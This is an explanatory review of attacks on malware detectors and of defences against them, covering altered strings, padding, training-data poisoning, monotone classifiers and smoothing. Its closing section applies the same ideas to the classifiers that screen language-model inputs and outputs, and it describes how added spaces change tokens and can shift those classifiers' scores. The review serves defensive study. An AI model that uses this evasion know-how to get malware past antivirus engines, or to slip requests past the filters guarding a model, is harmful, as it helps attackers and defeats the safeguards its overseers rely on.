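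The edited file must also still work, and Cohen's proof rules out any general method of checking that two programs are equivalent. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved behaviour as passing a set of tests. They add that a realistic attack should use edits that the attacker can automate, produce a file that looks plausible to an analyst, and survive any clean-up before the detector runs. An attack that relies on replacing spaces with tabs would fail that last condition if the defender normalised whitespace, as would one that relies on unused code if the defender removed it. Biggio and Roli point out that code that never runs is also useless against a detector that only monitors behaviour.

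*EGAMA-RC* (2026) still treats the need to keep malware working as the main difference from attacks on images. But malware authors can also make larger changes than image attackers can. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example for an image as one where the distance ‖*x* − *x̃*‖ between the original and the altered version is very small. The limit makes sense for images because a large enough change would turn a panda into a picture of something else. Malware only has to keep doing the same thing to serve its author's purposes, so the author can double its size or rewrite every line. Karbab notes that the distance between two versions in feature space can grow without limit while their behaviour stays identical.

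Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal. Small changes are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but a real attacker will make whatever changes are practical. A guarantee that a detector's verdict won't change within some small distance of a file is therefore of little use against malware. The highest possible score on the three-feature detector is 5, so any file with five harmless strings gets past it, whatever else it contains. *More Is Never Less* (2026) proposes a type of detector that prevents this by ensuring that added content never lowers the score.

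## What tests of malware detectors have found

Real detectors measure far more than three features. Researchers have often tested them by editing malware and scanning it again, and the published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers tested and how they tested it.

### Altering the text inside a program

In *MalFusion* (2024), Sri Shaila G and Michalis Faloutsos started with the source code of 13 malicious programs for routers and other small internet-connected devices. They compiled each program for two kinds of processor, with four compiler set-ups and five optimisation settings, which gave 40 files per program. They submitted 1,750 files to VirusTotal, including edited versions and some harmless files, and recorded how many of its 71 engines flagged each one. They counted a file as detected if at least eight engines flagged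 it.

An average of 25.4 engines flagged each original file in the main set for ARM processors, which many small devices use. A quarter of these files came from a compiler that obfuscates code by substituting instructions, adding false branches and scrambling the order of steps. The obfuscation didn't lower the average, so the engines were detecting something that remained after compilation.

The detection engines recognized this kind of malware mostly by its many readable strings, such as status messages and the commands it exchanges with the attacker's server. G and Faloutsos altered these strings in the source code and added a function that restored them when the program ran. The average number of engines detecting each file fell to 2.49, and no file reached the threshold of eight. In a second set of programs, the average fell from 29.3 to 2.5.

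The low counts didn't last. The table follows the ARM files over about two months.

| Version scanned | When | Average number of engines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | at the start | 25.4 |
| Strings altered | at the start | 2.49 |
| The same altered files | two weeks later | 20.5 |
| Filler commands added to the altered files | after that scan | 5.7 |
| The same files with filler | six weeks later | 23.0 |
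| Original strings altered in a different way | two months after the first alteration | 4.3 |

The last row suggests that vendors had mostly written signatures for the altered strings themselves. The function that restored the strings was still in the code, much like the decryptor in an early encrypted virus, so a signature for it might have caught both alterations.

The averages hide large differences between engines. Kaspersky's engine flagged 99.3% of the original ARM files but none of the altered ones. ESET's still caught 72.1% after the strings were changed, but none once the filler was added too. Symantec's detection rate rose from 29.3% to 61.4%, which G and Faloutsos left to later work to explain. Obfuscation also made a difference once vendors had caught up with the altered strings. The best engines then recognised over 90% of the altered files from ordinary compilers but only 57.0%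 of those from the obfuscating one.

These scans date from around 2021 and 2022 and cover a handful of malware families, and the attacker had the source code.

### Harmless programs with the wrong strings

G and Faloutsos then reversed the experiment. They took a harmless 41-line program that sorts numbers, which no engine flagged, and inserted the strings from each of seven malicious programs. The program looped over the strings but did nothing harmful with them. An average of 22.9 engines flagged the ARM versions, almost as many as had flagged the malware. When the researchers resubmitted the files a year later, the average had risen to 35.9.

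Few real programs contain the complete vocabulary of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), so a vendor might reasonably accept this kind of false alarm. The false alarms on the altered strings are harder to defend, because the researchers had made those strings up. After the altered malware had been on VirusTotal for a while, about seven engines on average flagged the sorting program when it contained those strings. A year later, the average was over 22. One engine flagged an altered version of "(null)", a common placeholder in ordinary software, but not the original.

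An attacker could therefore, in principle, plant a string in malware, wait for vendors to pick it up, and so get a harmless program flagged because it contains the same string. The rise over the year may mean that some vendors copied each other's verdicts, but the experiment didn't test that. The engines that caught the most malware were no better at avoiding these false alarms, since each flagged at least 20% of the harmless files that contained malware strings.

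Mislabelled training data can also make learned detectors easier to evade. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published in May 2026, researchers trained a classifier that 26.1% of their edited malware could evade. They then retrained it with edited malware wrongly labelled as harmless, which made up 0.5% of the training data, and the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The classifier's score on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996 out of 1, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

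That was an extreme case because every added file had the wrong label. When the same kind of file was added with correct labels, the classifier became harder to evade. But if an edited file fools the products a vendor relies on for labels, it will be labeled wrongly.

### Malware that every engine missed

Vendors in the string experiment could catch up because they had samples. For the EMBER2024 collection, Joyce and colleagues gathered a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal had flagged at first. The files were labeled malicious only after a new scan at least 30 days later.

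Some malware writers may have edited their files to avoid detection, while others may have written something new. The challenge set also leaves out malware that the products continued to miss. Its size doesn't show how often every engine fails, because the researchers took challenge files wherever they could find them but limited the number of ordinary files from each week.

The benchmark classifier's detection rate of 94.48% applies to the ordinary test set. For the challenge set, the researchers report two summary scores instead of an equivalent rate. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. PR AUC is the combined measure of detection and true alarms from their test of new families. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Each row below uses the same 303,000 harmless files.

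| Malicious files in the test | Number | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | not reported | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

By the first measure, the chance that a malicious file ranks below a harmless one rises from 0.3% to 4.6%, about fifteen times as high. Some of the much larger fall in PR AUC comes from the mix of files, as in the test of new families. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the ordinary set but only 0.02 on the challenge set, where malware is rare. Malware was even rarer in the new-family test (middle row), yet the score stayed near 0.9, so the challenge files must be harder to recognise than both the malware in the ordinary set and malware from new families.

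The classifier may have done poorly on the same files as the antivirus engines because it was trained on their verdicts.

Results for individual file types are less dependable. The Android part of the challenge set, for example, had only 256 malicious apps. A classifier trained only on Android apps had a PR AUC of 0.24 on this part, while the general classifier had 0.76.

### Old classifiers and current products

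The highest success rates against a learned detector come from attacks on an old one, the 2018 EMBER classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* used five programs, in six configurations, that edit Windows malware automatically. It kept the best result for each original file, judged mainly by its score on the EMBER classifier. Of the files that this classifier had originally detected, 98.35% evaded it after editing in one collection and 92.20% in the other.

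However, the classifier had detected only 42.1% of the first collection before editing. Editing raised the share of files it missed from 57.9% to 92.5%, an increase of about 35 percentage points. The EMBER2024 classifier caught 97.6% of the same unedited files, and the editing programs had little success against it. The researchers concluded that none of the programs could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size.

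They also scanned the edited files on VirusTotal. Many of its 70 engines were easy to fool, but most of the ten leading products they singled out resisted the edits well. The edits that worked best against EMBER often did poorly against commercial engines. The designers of AMG, one of the editing programs, had found the same thing in their own tests. After training against EMBER, AMG evaded that classifier 53.84% of the time but commercial engines only 2.31% of the time on average. Random edits did better against the commercial engines, at 11.65%.

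However, another program, MalwareTotal, had achieved success rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two unnamed commercial products, according to its designers. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the dataset's researchers had to replace MalwareTotal's usual commercial packer with a free one and worked on a different system.

Success rates don't show all the drawbacks of automatic editing. One program made the files in the second collection more than ten times as large on average. In the first collection, editing caused EMBER to detect 3,001 malicious files it had previously missed. The researchers also didn't check whether the edited files still worked. Files that evaded detection but no longer ran would count as successes in the table of results despite being useless to an attacker, so the true success rates for these programs could be lower.

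### Adding bytes to fool MalConv

MalConv, the network that reads a file's raw bytes, did surprisingly well in a recent test. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained it on a large collection of Windows files and picked 1,000 malicious test files that it detected. Canale then added bytes to these files or changed part of a header that modern Windows barely uses.

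| Edit | Share of the 1,000 files that evaded MalConv |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, up to 100 kilobytes | 0% |
| Bytes typical of harmless files | 0–1% |
| Changes to the header | 0.1% |
| 1 kilobyte, chosen with full knowledge of the network | 2.6% |
| 10 kilobytes, chosen with full knowledge of the network | 16.8% |

Adding random bytes is a poor way to attack a network that keeps only each filter's strongest response, because everything the network already responded to is still in the file. Canale estimated that 86% of what determined the score lay in the main body of the file, which the added bytes did not change. Knowing the network clearly helped the attack, as did having more room for added bytes, but five out of six files were still detected.

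However, the network also flags harmless programs. Canale had kept back 3,634 harmless programs built with a set of development tools that didn't appear in the training data. MalConv gave 18% of them a score above 0.999. At a threshold high enough to keep false alarms on such programs to 1%, the network would have caught no malware. A boosted-tree model that used structural features still caught 99.2%.

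The network had partly learned to recognise the tools that built the harmless files. A detector that treats unfamiliar software as malicious may be hard to evade, but it would also flag harmless programs that are new to it, making it unusable on computers where people run such programs. A low evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-positive rate measured on new kinds of harmless programs.

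### The same edit against different models

An edit that has no effect on one detector can severely weaken another. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models that compare pieces of compiled code and predict whether they do the same thing. Analysts can use such models to find relatives of known malware or copies of a flawed piece of code. The researchers made 9,565 variants of 620 ordinary programs, using eight kinds of edit that preserve a program's behaviour. The tests included no malware, so they measure how well the models match code, not how often they detect malware.

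The table shows the share of true matches each model found before and after two of the edits. The first edit moves whole blocks of code, and the second replaces or rearranges individual instructions.

| Model | Blocks moved | Instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| BinShot | 97.2% → 3.6% | 95.3% → 27.1% |
| Genius | 95.2% → 90.7% | 94.3% → 56.4% |
| Gemini | 90.5% → 85.7% | 88.6% → 55.4% |
| SAFE | 76.2% → 69.5% | 78.2% → 50.9% |
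| Trex | 89.7% → 86.1% | 90.5% → 83.1% |
| Asm2Vec | 69.8% → 68.7% | 81.9% → 73.3% |

BinShot processes a function as a sequence of instructions, without recording how the function's blocks connect, so it missed nearly every match after the blocks were moved. Genius and Gemini (an academic model unrelated to Google's) use a graph of those connections, which stays the same when the blocks are moved.

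When Uhm and colleagues altered the graph by applying three kinds of obfuscation together, the share of matches found by Genius fell from 95.2% to 27.2%, and the share found by Gemini fell from 90.5% to 18.3%. BinShot was less affected. The obfuscation tool was an updated version of the one used in the string experiment, where it had made no difference to the average number of engines that detected the malware. Those engines relied on text, which the tool doesn't change, while Genius and Gemini relied on the structure that it rearranges.

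The researchers also created false matches. By adding at most 20 instructions that never ran, they made BinShot match unrelated functions in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on which function they were imitating. With up to 100 instructions, the rate was about 99% or higher for all ten functions they tried. The same additions fooled the other models much less consistently. Genius, for instance, still gave the right answer at least 94% of the time.

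### Attacking a whole pipeline

In a real product, a file that gets past one detector usually meets another. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer pipeline from publicly available parts. The first layer has 236 YARA rules and a list of hashes of known Windows files. The second is a set of boosted trees that uses EMBER features. The third runs a file in an emulator and passes the log to a neural network. The researchers tuned each version of the pipeline to flag about 1% of harmless test files.

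The researchers attacked the detection pipeline with 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families. A search program, limited to 500 queries, chose what to add to the files, either content from harmless programs or a small amount of padding. It queried only the parts of the pipeline that the attacker was assumed to have, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. The researchers then ran the finished files through the whole pipeline.

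| What the attacker has | Share of attacks that the signatures stopped |
|---|---|
| Only a public model similar to the second layer | about 75% |
| The signatures and the public model | about 25% |
| The actual second-layer model | about 75% |
| The signatures and the actual second-layer model | about 25% |

These figures are for the standard version of the pipeline. The more an attacker knew, the more often files that fooled the attacker's own copy also fooled the complete system. Stealing the second-layer model did not help attackers get past the signatures, so the first and third rows are the same.

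The 75% figure is surprisingly high for a layer that settled only about 13% of the ordinary test files. Part of the reason seems to be that the attack copied content from harmless programs, which can happen to match a rule. An attacker who has the rules can avoid copying such content. The signatures could also reflect later knowledge of the malware, since the researchers collected them in 2025 and the malware dates from 2022.

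The standard pipeline was the most robust version against nearly every attacker, but it was slow. It sends a file to the emulator unless the first two layers have flagged it as malicious or recognised it as a known Windows file, so most harmless files are emulated. It averaged at least four seconds per file, so 10,000 new files would take a single machine about 11 hours.

Ponte and colleagues made the pipeline roughly ten times faster by letting the second layer clear any file with a very low score. An attacker who gets a file's score low enough can therefore bypass the emulator. The researchers also reduced training time by training the third layer only on files that the second could not classify confidently. The most heavily filtered version still caught about 96% of ordinary malware, but its third layer, trained on 3,373 files instead of 67,611, stopped almost none of the attacks that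 reached it.

On average, a more moderate setting lost less than 10% of the detection rate under attack compared with the standard version. Results on ordinary malware alone would have given little reason to prefer it.

Even unsuccessful attacks can slow detection. Edited files are larger, which slows the second layer, and those that get past it take up time in the emulator. The researchers did not disguise what the malware did when it ran, and they never tuned an attack against the complete pipeline. They expect that an attacker who did would be at least as successful as they were.

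### Attempts, thresholds and missing layers

Attackers had much more help in some tests than in others, which explains some of the gap between Canale's 0% and the 98.35% against EMBER.

| Test | Target | What guided the edits |
|---|---|---|
| G and Faloutsos | VirusTotal's engines | a guess that the engines relied on strings |
| *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* | 2018 EMBER classifier | repeated attempts against EMBER or another classifier, with the best of six results kept |
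| Canale | MalConv | nothing, or the network's complete workings |
| Ponte and colleagues | three-layer pipeline | up to 500 queries to a copy of one or two layers |

Queries have almost no downside in a laboratory, but an attacker who tests edits on VirusTotal may give vendors a new sample with each attempt. The string experiment shows how much vendors can do with one sample in two weeks. Testing on a private copy of the product avoids this, but a copy kept offline can't show how the vendor's cloud service would respond.

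The choice of threshold can matter as much as the edit. Suppose the designer of the three-feature detector raised its threshold from 3 to 4 to reduce false alarms. The malicious file that scored 4 in the earlier example would then get through after one extra harmless string instead of three. Ponte and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of about 1%. A real product would need a lower rate, so a vendor using their second layer would have to raise its threshold, which would make the layer easier to evade than the tests suggest.

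Thresholds also go out of date. Canale trained a boosted-tree model on three months of files and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In two of the following months, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%. Meanwhile, families that the model had never seen grew from 1.3% of a month's malware to as much as 18%. No one had edited these files to fool the model, but it caught 70 to 96% of the malware from new families, compared with 97 to 99% from families it knew.

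The string experiment counted a file as detected only if enough engines flagged it. A file that only two or three engines flagged therefore counted as undetected, although those engines would have protected their users. People with other products might not have been protected, and users can't tell from the average whether their own product would have caught the file. The VirusTotal scans also leave out the behaviour monitoring that might have stopped the program once it started.

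## Ways to make a learned detector harder to evade

When an edit gets malware past a detector, defenders can retrain the detector on files edited the same way, but the attacker can then look for a different edit. Other defences try to stop a whole class of edits from working in advance, which usually makes the detector less accurate.

### Retraining on files that got through

In adversarial training, the defender trains the detector on malware altered to evade it. A program edits known malware until the current detector classifies it as benign. The defender labels the edited files malicious, adds them to the training set and retrains the detector. The retrained detector has weak spots of its own, so the defender repeats the process until few edits succeed or the budget runs out.

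Suppose we added many malicious files padded with harmless strings to the three-feature detector's training set. Those strings would no longer be good evidence that a file is harmless, so training would move their weight from −0.5 towards zero. But if none of the new files hid an encrypted section, the weight on that trait would stay near 3, and hiding the section would evade the detector as well as before. Adversarial training therefore protects mainly against edits like those in the training set, and it doesn't guarantee protection even against them.

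The benefit also varies between detectors. *More Is Never Less* simulated 30 months of attacks on Android malware detectors. Each month, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector added code from harmless apps to every malicious app. An analyst then labelled the 400 apps that the detector had classified with the least confidence, and the detector learned from them. Without this feedback, the attack succeeded against nearly all the malware that most detectors had caught. With it, the success rate fell to 26% for one neural network and 55% for another, but only to 81% for a set of boosted trees. The attack still succeeded every time against a simple detector that adds up weights.

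Vendors also regularly retrain their detectors on recent files to keep up with changes in malware and ordinary software, whether or not anyone has tried to fool the detectors. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) measured how detection worsens without this retraining. A classifier trained on files up to March 2013 caught 68% of the malware that arrived next, but only 47% of the malware of June 2014, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. A classifier trained on files up to June 2014 caught 77% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Routine retraining picks up an evasive edit only after an attacker has used it and somebody has labelled the file correctly, whereas adversarial training tries to prepare the detector beforehand.

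### Training files that the attacker chose

Retraining lets attackers influence the detector, because they write many of the files it learns from. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how an attacker could exploit this against Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote signatures for network worms. One version of Polygraph collected samples of a worm, found every string that occurred in all of them, and flagged any message that contained all those strings.

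The attacker prepares *k* meaningless strings and includes each one in each copy of the worm with probability *q*. After Polygraph has collected *s* samples, an average of

*m* = *kq*^*s*

of these strings have appeared in every sample, so they go into the signature. A new copy contains all *m* of them with probability *q*^*m*, so the signature misses about 1 − *q*^*m* of new copies. The table applies this formula to 400 strings, each included with probability 0.995, so that a typical copy leaves out just two.

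| Samples collected | Meaningless strings in the signature | Share of new copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380 | 85% |
| 100 | 242 | 70% |
| 500 | 33 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1% |

Polygraph eventually learns a working signature, but the worm spreads while Polygraph collects samples. Newsome and colleagues calculated that, in a scenario that favoured the defender, Polygraph would normally stop a worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers, but attacks of this kind would let it reach 33%.

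Every sample in this attack is a real worm with the correct label, so careful labelling would not prevent it, as it would have prevented the damage from the mislabelled files described earlier. The problem is not limited to Polygraph. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a later conference presentation, gives lower bounds on how long any algorithm that extracts patterns in this way takes to reach a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

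Newsome and colleagues suggest analysing what each string does before putting it in a signature. A worm that exploits a flaw has to send certain bytes to trigger it, and the flaw, rather than the worm's author, determines what those bytes are. A learner that could distinguish these bytes from filler would be much harder to mislead.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

Padding works against the three-feature detector because its score, 3*a* + 2*b* − 0.5*c*, has a negative term. Dropping that term leaves 3*a* + 2*b*. The table compares the two scores, with the threshold still at 3.

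| File | Score with −0.5*c* | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original malicious file, with two harmless strings | 4 (alarm) | 5 (alarm) |
| The same file with 20 more harmless strings | −6 | 5 (alarm) |
| The original file with its encrypted section hidden | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless password manager with an encrypted section and two harmless strings | 2 | 3 (alarm) |

Padding the malicious file can't get it past the new detector, but hiding trait *a* still lowers its score from 5 to 2, below the threshold. The password manager now sets off a false alarm because its help text no longer lowers its score. Raising the threshold to 4 would clear the password manager, but would also clear any malware that has an encrypted section and doesn't read the keyboard.

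A detector of this kind is a monotone classifier, which means that raising a feature's value never lowers the score. This prevents evasion only if attackers can't easily lower the features, so Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of features and considered which way an attacker could easily change each one. They kept imported functions, since adding an import is trivial but removing one may break the program. They dropped network addresses, which an attacker can change at will. A digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they counted its absence as suspicious.

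Averaged over five test periods, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Combining the two kinds of classifier, so that a file is flagged if either one flags it, recovered most of that loss. One such pair caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Its monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware, and the attacker could not get those files past it with any of the easy edits. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so those files could still evade detection.

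Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018, alongside ordinary ones. The monotone models caught less malware overall, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. Microsoft's examples also cast some doubt on digital signatures as evidence that a file is harmless. The makers of several malware families had obtained trusted certificates, often by impersonating real companies. Incer and colleagues made this harder by accepting only signatures from a vetted list of well-known signers, while Microsoft's monotone models don't use certificates as evidence of harmlessness.

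Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to MalConv by forbidding negative weights. An attacker who knew the ordinary network and could append any number of bytes got 95.4% of malicious files past it. (Canale's figure was much lower, possibly in part because those attacks added only 10 kilobytes.) Against the restricted network, 0.6% got through. Accuracy on unedited files fell from 94.1% to 89.4%, mostly because the network missed more malware.

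In theory the 0.6% should have been zero, but the network had learned to treat the special value that pads short files as weak evidence of malware, probably because malicious files in the training set were shorter on average. Appending a section to a small file displaced some of this padding, so adding bytes removed some of that evidence from the network's input. Appending random bytes worked just as well. Fleshman and colleagues note that setting the numbers learned for the padding value to zero would fix this.

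*More Is Never Less* presents MalSets, the newest monotone design, which tries to lose less accuracy than earlier ones. MalSets converts each trait of an Android app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. A final layer with no negative weights turns these values into a score, so adding traits can't lower it. None of the five kinds of attack tested got any detected malware past it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 38.4 out of 100. The same design without the monotone restriction scored 48.1, and earlier monotone designs scored between 13.1 and 23.9.

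Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every trait of a malicious one plus a few more, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. This apparently applied to 32% of the malware when the detector could use only 10,000 chosen traits, but to 3% when it could use them all. More detailed features therefore reduce this loss.

Because padding a file can't help it evade a monotone classifier, an attacker's natural next move is to remove or hide evidence. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotone classifiers with neural networks trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. The monotone classifiers had stronger guarantees against insertions, but the networks held up better when the attacker could make any kind of change.

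### What every robust detector has in common

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that every detector robust to edits is in effect a monotone classifier, even if it doesn't look like one.

Their definition of "robust" starts from a list *M* of edits that the attacker can make. With features *f*, score *g* and threshold *t* as before, the detector is robust if, for every program *x* and every program *x*′ that the edits in *M* can produce from it,

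*g*(*f*(*x*)) ≥ *t* implies *g*(*f*(*x*′)) ≥ *t*.

So no permitted edit, however large, can make a flagged file pass as clean. The definition doesn't require the detector to be accurate (one that flags every file is perfectly robust), and it doesn't protect against edits outside *M*.

The theorem states that any robust detector can be split into two steps without changing its verdicts. One step, *h*, converts the original features into new ones that permitted edits can't lower. The other is a monotone classifier that works on the new features. A simple choice of *h* shows why such a split always exists. Let the only new feature be the detector's own verdict, 1 for an alarm and 0 for a pass. Permitted edits can't lower it, because the detector is robust, and flagging every file with a 1 is a monotone rule. (The published proof uses the score instead of the verdict, which needs the slightly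 stronger assumption that permitted edits never lower the score at all.)

This choice cannot be used to build a detector, because it requires already having one. But the theorem shows that requiring a classifier to be monotone does not in itself make a detector worse, provided that the designer can find the right features. Suppose an attacker can replace one Windows function for creating files with an equivalent one. The count for the old function then falls, so a monotone classifier that uses that count is vulnerable. The sum of the two functions' counts is safe to use because it stays the same.

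ERDALT, a system by Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of edited malware. It would be provably robust if the examples included every change that an attacker's edits could make to the features. In practice they won't, so its robustness has to be measured.

The researchers ran eight automatic attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The table gives the share of files that none of the attacks got past the detector, and the detector's ROC AUC on unedited files as a percentage.

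| Detector | ROC AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Monotone boosted trees, EMBER features | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees, 40 features chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees, the same 40 features | 76.2% | 100% |
| Boosted trees, only EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
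| ERDALT, EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Making the trees monotone did not make them more robust with the ordinary EMBER features, because many of those features are proportions, such as the share of bytes with a given value, and adding other bytes lowers them. With the 40 hand-picked features, monotone trees were fully robust in theory as well as in the test, as long as the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. But their AUC was 16 points lower than ordinary trees', which had already resisted 99% of the attacks.

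Adversarial training appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, the attacks all came from one software toolkit, which seems to have supplied the training examples too, and adversarial training should do well against attacks similar to its training examples. The 100% result for boosted trees on selected EMBER features also depends on known attacks, and a test of only 200 files could easily have missed a true failure rate of 1%.

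### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A small edit that changes the classification of one copy is less likely to change the majority vote.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that labels each file by a vote over 50 randomly altered copies. The classifier uses 2,381 EMBER features, divided into groups of about 50. Each copy has some randomly chosen groups set to zero and random noise added to some of the remaining features. The classifier was trained on malware altered in the same way.

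The vote also yields a certificate. If *p* is a cautious lower estimate of the share of all possible altered copies that would get the majority verdict, and σ is the size of the noise, the certified radius is

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. In an example from the paper, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious". Allowing for chance, the researchers put *p* at about 0.78, and with σ = 0.3 this gives a radius of about 0.23. The certificate then promises, with 99.9% confidence, that the verdict stays the same if the feature values move by a total distance of less than 0.23. It doesn't promise that the verdict is correct.

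That distance is measured in feature space, which limits its use against malware. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 50 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.3. If one of the features is the file size in bytes, adding a single space changes it by 1, which puts the file outside the radius. The formula also assumes normally distributed noise on every feature, but Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features and blank out others, so the usual proof doesn't cover their system.

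The test results are also weak evidence about real evasion. When the researchers used a program to replace instructions in malware with equivalent ones, the unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only when they also corrupted the features directly. With 40% of the feature groups corrupted, the unprotected classifier caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed classifier had trained on this kind of corruption, and an attacker may be unable to produce it in a working program.

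Smoothing didn't reduce accuracy on unedited files in this test, though each verdict took 50 classifications instead of one. After smoothing, MalConv caught 97.11% of unedited malware, down from 99.26%.

### A second model that looks for tampering

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model to spot inputs altered to fool the classifier. Researchers proposed many such detectors for image classifiers around 2016 and 2017, hoping that recognising a doctored picture would be easier than classifying it correctly.

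Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered inputs and defeated them all. One detector, a neural network trained to tell altered images of handwritten digits from ordinary ones, caught 98% of new altered images when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra label, "altered", and searched for images that it would label as the wrong digit instead of "altered". They succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. Of the ten defences, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew of them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

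The failure of these ten detectors doesn't rule out a better one, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. A system that can either label an input or reject it as altered is robust at distance *e* for an input *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of *x* within distance *e*. Tramèr proved that a system with this robustness can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance *e*/2.

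The new classifier receives an altered input *y*, which lies within *e*/2 of the original *x*. It runs the old system on *y* and, if the system gives a label, returns that label. If the system rejects *y*, the classifier searches everything within *e*/2 of *y* for an input that the system accepts, and returns the label of that input. The search must succeed, because *x* itself is within reach and the system accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most *e*/2 from *y*, and so at most

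*e*/2 + *e*/2 = *e*

from *x*. The old system never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is correct.

The search would take impractically long for a neural network, but it needs no new training data, and researchers have found no way to gain much robustness from extra computation alone. Claiming that a detector is robust therefore implies that a nearly as robust classifier is possible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the implied classifier would have been far more robust than any known one. One detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains the inflated results.

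Suppose a weak image classifier fails after changes of size 1, and somebody adds a detector and reports that the pair withstands changes of size 4. The pair could then be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size 2. If nobody knows how to build such a classifier, the tests most likely missed an attack. The theorem doesn't rule out a breakthrough or a modest gain. A robust classifier at distance *e*/2 can likewise be turned into a slow detector at distance *e*, so the option to reject inputs may roughly double the size of change that a system can handle. An added detector can also catch attackers who don't know about it.

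The argument applies only partly to malware. It requires a distance measure that is the same in both directions and a limit on how far the attacker can change the input, but malware authors face no such limit. If an antivirus product rejects files by blocking every one that the second model flags as altered, that model becomes another malware detector, and harmless programs that are packed or heavily compressed will add to its false alarms.

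## Language models and text filters as detectors

Carlini and Wagner defeated add-on detectors for image classifiers. AI developers now add similar detectors to language models. A classifier checks the model's inputs and outputs for harmful requests or for instructions planted in a document. Security companies also use language models themselves as detectors, by giving them suspicious code and asking whether it is malicious.

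Both methods respond to a text's meaning, so rewording should affect them much less than it affects byte-pattern matching. But the model still receives the text as tokens, which small edits can change.

### How added spaces change the tokens

A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a common word together with the space before it. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. The table shows how a typical tokenizer would cut one harmless phrase, with each dot standing for a space. Other tokenizers may cut the phrase differently.

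| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Sort the holiday photos | `Sort` `·the` `·holiday` `·photos` |
| The same, with two spaces before "holiday" | `Sort` `·the` `·` `·holiday` `·photos` |
| The same, with a space between the letters of "photos" | `Sort` `·the` `·holiday` `·p` `·h` `·o` `·t` `·o` `·s` |

A person reads the same request in every row. The model converts each token into a list of learned numbers, much as MalConv does with bytes. In the last row, six lists for single letters replace the one for "photos", so the model has to work out the word from its spelling. Large models can usually do this, but a small classifier trained on few spaced-out words may give the phrase a different score. Published tests have found that prompt classifiers can be sensitive to such changes. Normalisation undoes some of them, with the same risk of damaging text in which the spacing matters.

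### Training on generated requests

The simplest text filter is a list of forbidden words. A list that includes "mustard gas" would block a student's question about the gas's use in the First World War, but miss a dangerous request that describes the gas without naming it or is written in another language.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's alternative. The method starts from a "constitution", written rules about which content to allow and which to block. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas.

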